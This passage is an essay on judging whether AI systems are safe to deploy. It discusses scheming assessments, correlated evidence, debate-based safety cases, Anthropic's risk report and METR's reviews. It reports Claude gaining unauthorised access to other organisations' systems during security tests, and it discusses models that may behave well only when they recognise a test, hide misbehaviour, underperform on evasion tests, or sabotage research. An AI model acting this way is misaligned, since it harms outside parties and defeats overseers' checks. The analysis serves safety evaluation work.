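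Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied political opinions more directly in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. An AI system read the views of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that it predicted the members would endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This result measures whether people like a statement, and they may like one because it is vague about what divides them.

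Without an answer key, researchers could test whether debate makes verdicts more stable. They could have several panels hear the same question argued by different pairs of debaters, and ask each panel again a month later. If the verdict depended on which debaters a panel heard, the council would have little reason to trust it. Stable verdicts would be more encouraging, but they could also result from a prejudice that every panel shares.

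### Choosing a line across the harbour

Before the council has to choose between the two groups of residents, a debate could still establish how many people in each area couldn't leave in time, how deep the water would be, and whether the city had promised protection to either group. Some of these facts might settle the matter. If a flood would kill people in the care home but only damage the ground floors of the flats, councillors with very different values would probably all choose the northern line.

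Suppose instead that the city can move the care home, and that floods would damage property in both areas without threatening lives. Alice could then stop arguing that the northern line is better and argue only that no available plan is better than it. If Bob can't name a better plan, such as a slightly longer line that shelters both areas for a little more money, the council has some grounds to treat the northern line as a reasonable choice. It may have equally good grounds to treat the southern line as one.

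The councillors would still have to choose, and they shouldn't let the AI system present this choice as a calculation. A formula based on property value might favour the flats, while one that gives extra weight to long-standing communities might favour the fishing quarter, so whoever picks the weights largely decides where the line goes. The council could ask the system to show which weights would reverse its recommendation, then hold a hearing for both groups of residents and vote.

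If the council votes for the northern line because it wants the old quarter to survive, it should say so. The owners of the flats could then check every factual claim, agree that the procedure was fair, and still think the council had chosen wrongly. They might not have made any mistake that a debate could expose.

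## Deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy

The flood barrier is an invented example, but AI companies regularly face a similar decision in real life when they consider whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, to the public or to their own staff. They need to forecast what the system will do in situations nobody has tried, and they need experts who can interpret experiments. They also have to think about strategy, because a system with hidden aims could behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

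*Automated alignment is harder than you think* bases this decision on an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new system isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that the estimate requires judging, without clear criteria, what to infer about the system from indirect measurements and how far separate pieces of evidence share the same errors.

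### What indirect measurements show

Nobody can safely test whether a new AI system would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers instead measure things like how honestly it answers test questions, or they study another model that they deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much they can infer about the new system from each result.

A debate about safety could easily end on a question whose answer the judge can't look up, such as whether an experiment on a model trained to misbehave is relevant to a system that nobody trained that way. Experts may disagree about the answer. Narrowing the debate still helps if the final question is easier than the original one, but the paper leaves open how often that is true.

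AI systems do a growing share of this research, and they can make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI agent saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the file name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. A model that attacks systems it believes are simulated may be harmless elsewhere, or it may be too ready to believe that it is in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety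 advocate, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim.

### Evidence that fails together

If eleven independent considerations each favor the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if all eleven rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and they are no better than chance when it is false, the majority is right about 84% of the time (0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 50%). Adding more considerations that rest on the same assumption can't raise this above 90%. If the majority were always wrong when the assumption is false, it would be right only 74% of the time overall.

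The paper's example is ten studies that each suggest a system isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each study halves the odds. Ten independent studies would reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 2%. That is roughly eighty times as high, even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake of its own.

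Shared errors are hard to find. AI agents with the same training data may have the same blind spots, and human reviewers share biases too. Comparing the studies two at a time isn't enough, because a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

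Debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine considerations that are each right only, say, 70% of the time. Stable arguments can tolerate related errors, but only when each piece of evidence is very reliable.

A company could ask an AI system to pick out the most important studies, but it would then have to trust the system's choice. The paper suggests asking instead for a few new studies that capture what the whole body of research found. Developers would score these by how well a separate system could predict the original conclusions from them. People could check the new studies more easily. But if the original research all rests on a false theory, new studies with a perfect score will repeat the error.

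### An argument with some of the evidence left blank

Three of the paper's four authors had tried a year earlier to write out the whole justification for deploying a system. A *safety case* sets out, claim by claim and with evidence, why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the system through debate and then defend four claims:

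1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The developer needs all four, so doubts about each one add up.

The second claim depends on people the most. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that sets out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every path through them. They assume that this process, which would be impractical to run, would mostly reach the truth, and that debate gives nearly the same answers with far less work. Both assumptions could be wrong. Some truths may be known only through heuristics learned from many examples, which nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues worry more about false claims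 that someone can defend convincingly, for example by using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument.

The process also needs what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, meaning that judges, or models imitating them, reliably reward correct answers on the questions they see. Random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones won't. A developer could measure judges' mistakes in mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results may not carry over to research questions without known answers. It is also unclear how rare mistakes would need to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case, even though they excluded questions about values.

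Buhl and colleagues drew the argument as a diagram with a box for each piece of evidence, and left some boxes blank. One blank box is for evidence that small changes in the judges' answers wouldn't change the conclusion. Another is for evidence that, if training fails, the main cause will be systems avoiding strategies they don't want training to reinforce. Buhl and colleagues call their belief in this second claim "mostly a hunch".

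They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case this way, and they suggest combining it with other, independent arguments so that no single argument has to be flawless. The 2026 paper's warning about shared errors applies to that suggestion too. But an outsider can at least see from the diagram where evidence is missing.

### Checking a company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, mainly in two models, Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. The table lists some of these claims and the reasons behind them, and shows which parts an outsider with access to the records could check and which remain judgements.

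| What Anthropic argues | What an outsider could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight unnoticed | How they score when testers ask them to try | Whether they tried as hard as they could |
| Experience with earlier models makes hidden, widespread misalignment unlikely | How the earlier models behaved | Whether the new models are similar enough |
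| Deliberate attempts to train misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely | What those attempts produced | Whether ordinary training could produce something subtler by accident |
| The company's alignment tests make it unlikely | The transcripts of the tests | Whether the models behaved well because they recognised a test |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Which threats are on it | Whether an important one is missing |

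Anthropic considers hidden misalignment that is both severe and widespread "very unlikely". It gives the three reasons in the table and a fourth about how it trained the models. Each reason on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support a stronger conclusion if they were largely independent, but they overlap. The record of earlier models and the alignment tests are both reassuring only if a model couldn't misbehave without leaving signs. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may be better at hiding misbehavior than it believes.

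The overall rating is also a judgement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An outsider could confirm that the incidents happened, but no rule determines how much they should change the rating. Anthropic accepted that the evidence could still support "very low".

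Even a factual claim, such as the number of incidents, depends on how well someone searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which led to a fourth. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, so the reviewer may share blind spots with the models under review. An outsider could check for this by repeating the review with a different company's model.

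The report also covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research. According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but has not yet doubled its speed. The company is less confident about this than before because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. The estimate depends on how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. If a team finishes a project in six months and staff guess that it would have taken eleven without AI, they will estimate that AI made the work 1.8 times as fast, but if it would really have taken thirteen, AI more than doubled the speed.

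METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

- The company's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and draws on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
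- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz's summary is that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

Reviewers can therefore accept a company's conclusion without accepting its argument. This may be sensible, but a reader who accepts the conclusion because the reviewers did is relying on their judgement instead of checking a justification.

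### Publishing the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too general and imprecise. For example, if a company rates a risk as "low" and no disaster follows, the rating looks equally good whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests.

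Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

Publication would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer in a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress, could take part. Companies would also find it harder to hire an overly friendly evaluator, because others could see how thorough the evaluation was.

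METR hasn't fully achieved this itself. When it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will always leave gaps.

Published evidence gives people more to read, so it doesn't by itself produce a short justification. But it can help expose shared errors, because scientists with different training may question an assumption that everyone at the company accepts. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system would probably have to rely on those scientists' conclusions, and the scientists may disagree.

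### Which research people can evaluate

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking research on AI safety, including research done by AI systems. The easiest work to evaluate aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Much safety research is harder to evaluate but still resembles ordinary science, where people can run experiments or check formal proofs. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can do little except think about it. For example, experiments can show whether a new training method reduces lying in a set of tests, but it is largely a conceptual question whether those tests would catch a system that waits until after testing to lie.

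Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating work and evaluating the process behind it. Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can check what it says or look into who wrote it and how. People who review a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack such evidence about an AI system, so they have to examine the work itself more closely.

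Carlsmith proposes having AI systems do a huge amount of the research that people can evaluate well. Some of that research would improve methods, such as debate, for checking everything else, which would make conceptual research by AI systems easier to trust. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this but also considers failure plausible.

Deciding whether to deploy an AI system takes both empirical and conceptual research. Experiments can show how the system behaved in thousands of situations, but concluding that it will behave the same way in new ones is partly a conceptual step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that even work that looks routine involves judgement. For example, when AI agents search for bad behaviour in another model, it takes judgement to choose which behaviours to look for and to interpret the results.

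### Tests that are unsafe to run

Deploying a system is the most direct way to find out whether it is safe to deploy. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while a safe test in a dish may show little about what the drug does in a person.

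Developers who want more capable systems have reasonable options between these extremes. They can let a system trade with pretend money, then real money, and learn from its losses. They may not be able to judge a research idea in advance, but a good one eventually improves a benchmark score. Griffin thinks there may be no equivalent for the safety of extremely capable systems. Testing safety directly could cause a catastrophe, and rewarding research that looks good to reviewers may produce research that only looks good.

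Tests that seem safe can also be unsafe. Anthropic's security tests were supposed to run in a simulation, but a configuration mistake exposed real organisations to them.

This problem is less serious if findings about current models also apply to much more capable ones. If capabilities grow gradually, a company may be able to learn from small failures before a large one is possible. One commenter on the note is encouraged that progress so far has been fast but continuous. After a sudden jump in capabilities, the company would have to rely on tests of systems unlike the one it was about to deploy.

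Another commenter worries that someone may understand the whole case for a system's safety but be unable to explain it to the government or chief executive who makes the final decision. The commenter compares this to the US Army officers who had to take the physicists' word that an atomic bomb wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. It might be possible to have a different expert vouch for each step, such as a leading mathematician for the proofs and engineers for the design, but the commenter "wouldn't bet the world on it". Each expert could be right about their own step without anyone having checked that the steps together make the system safe.
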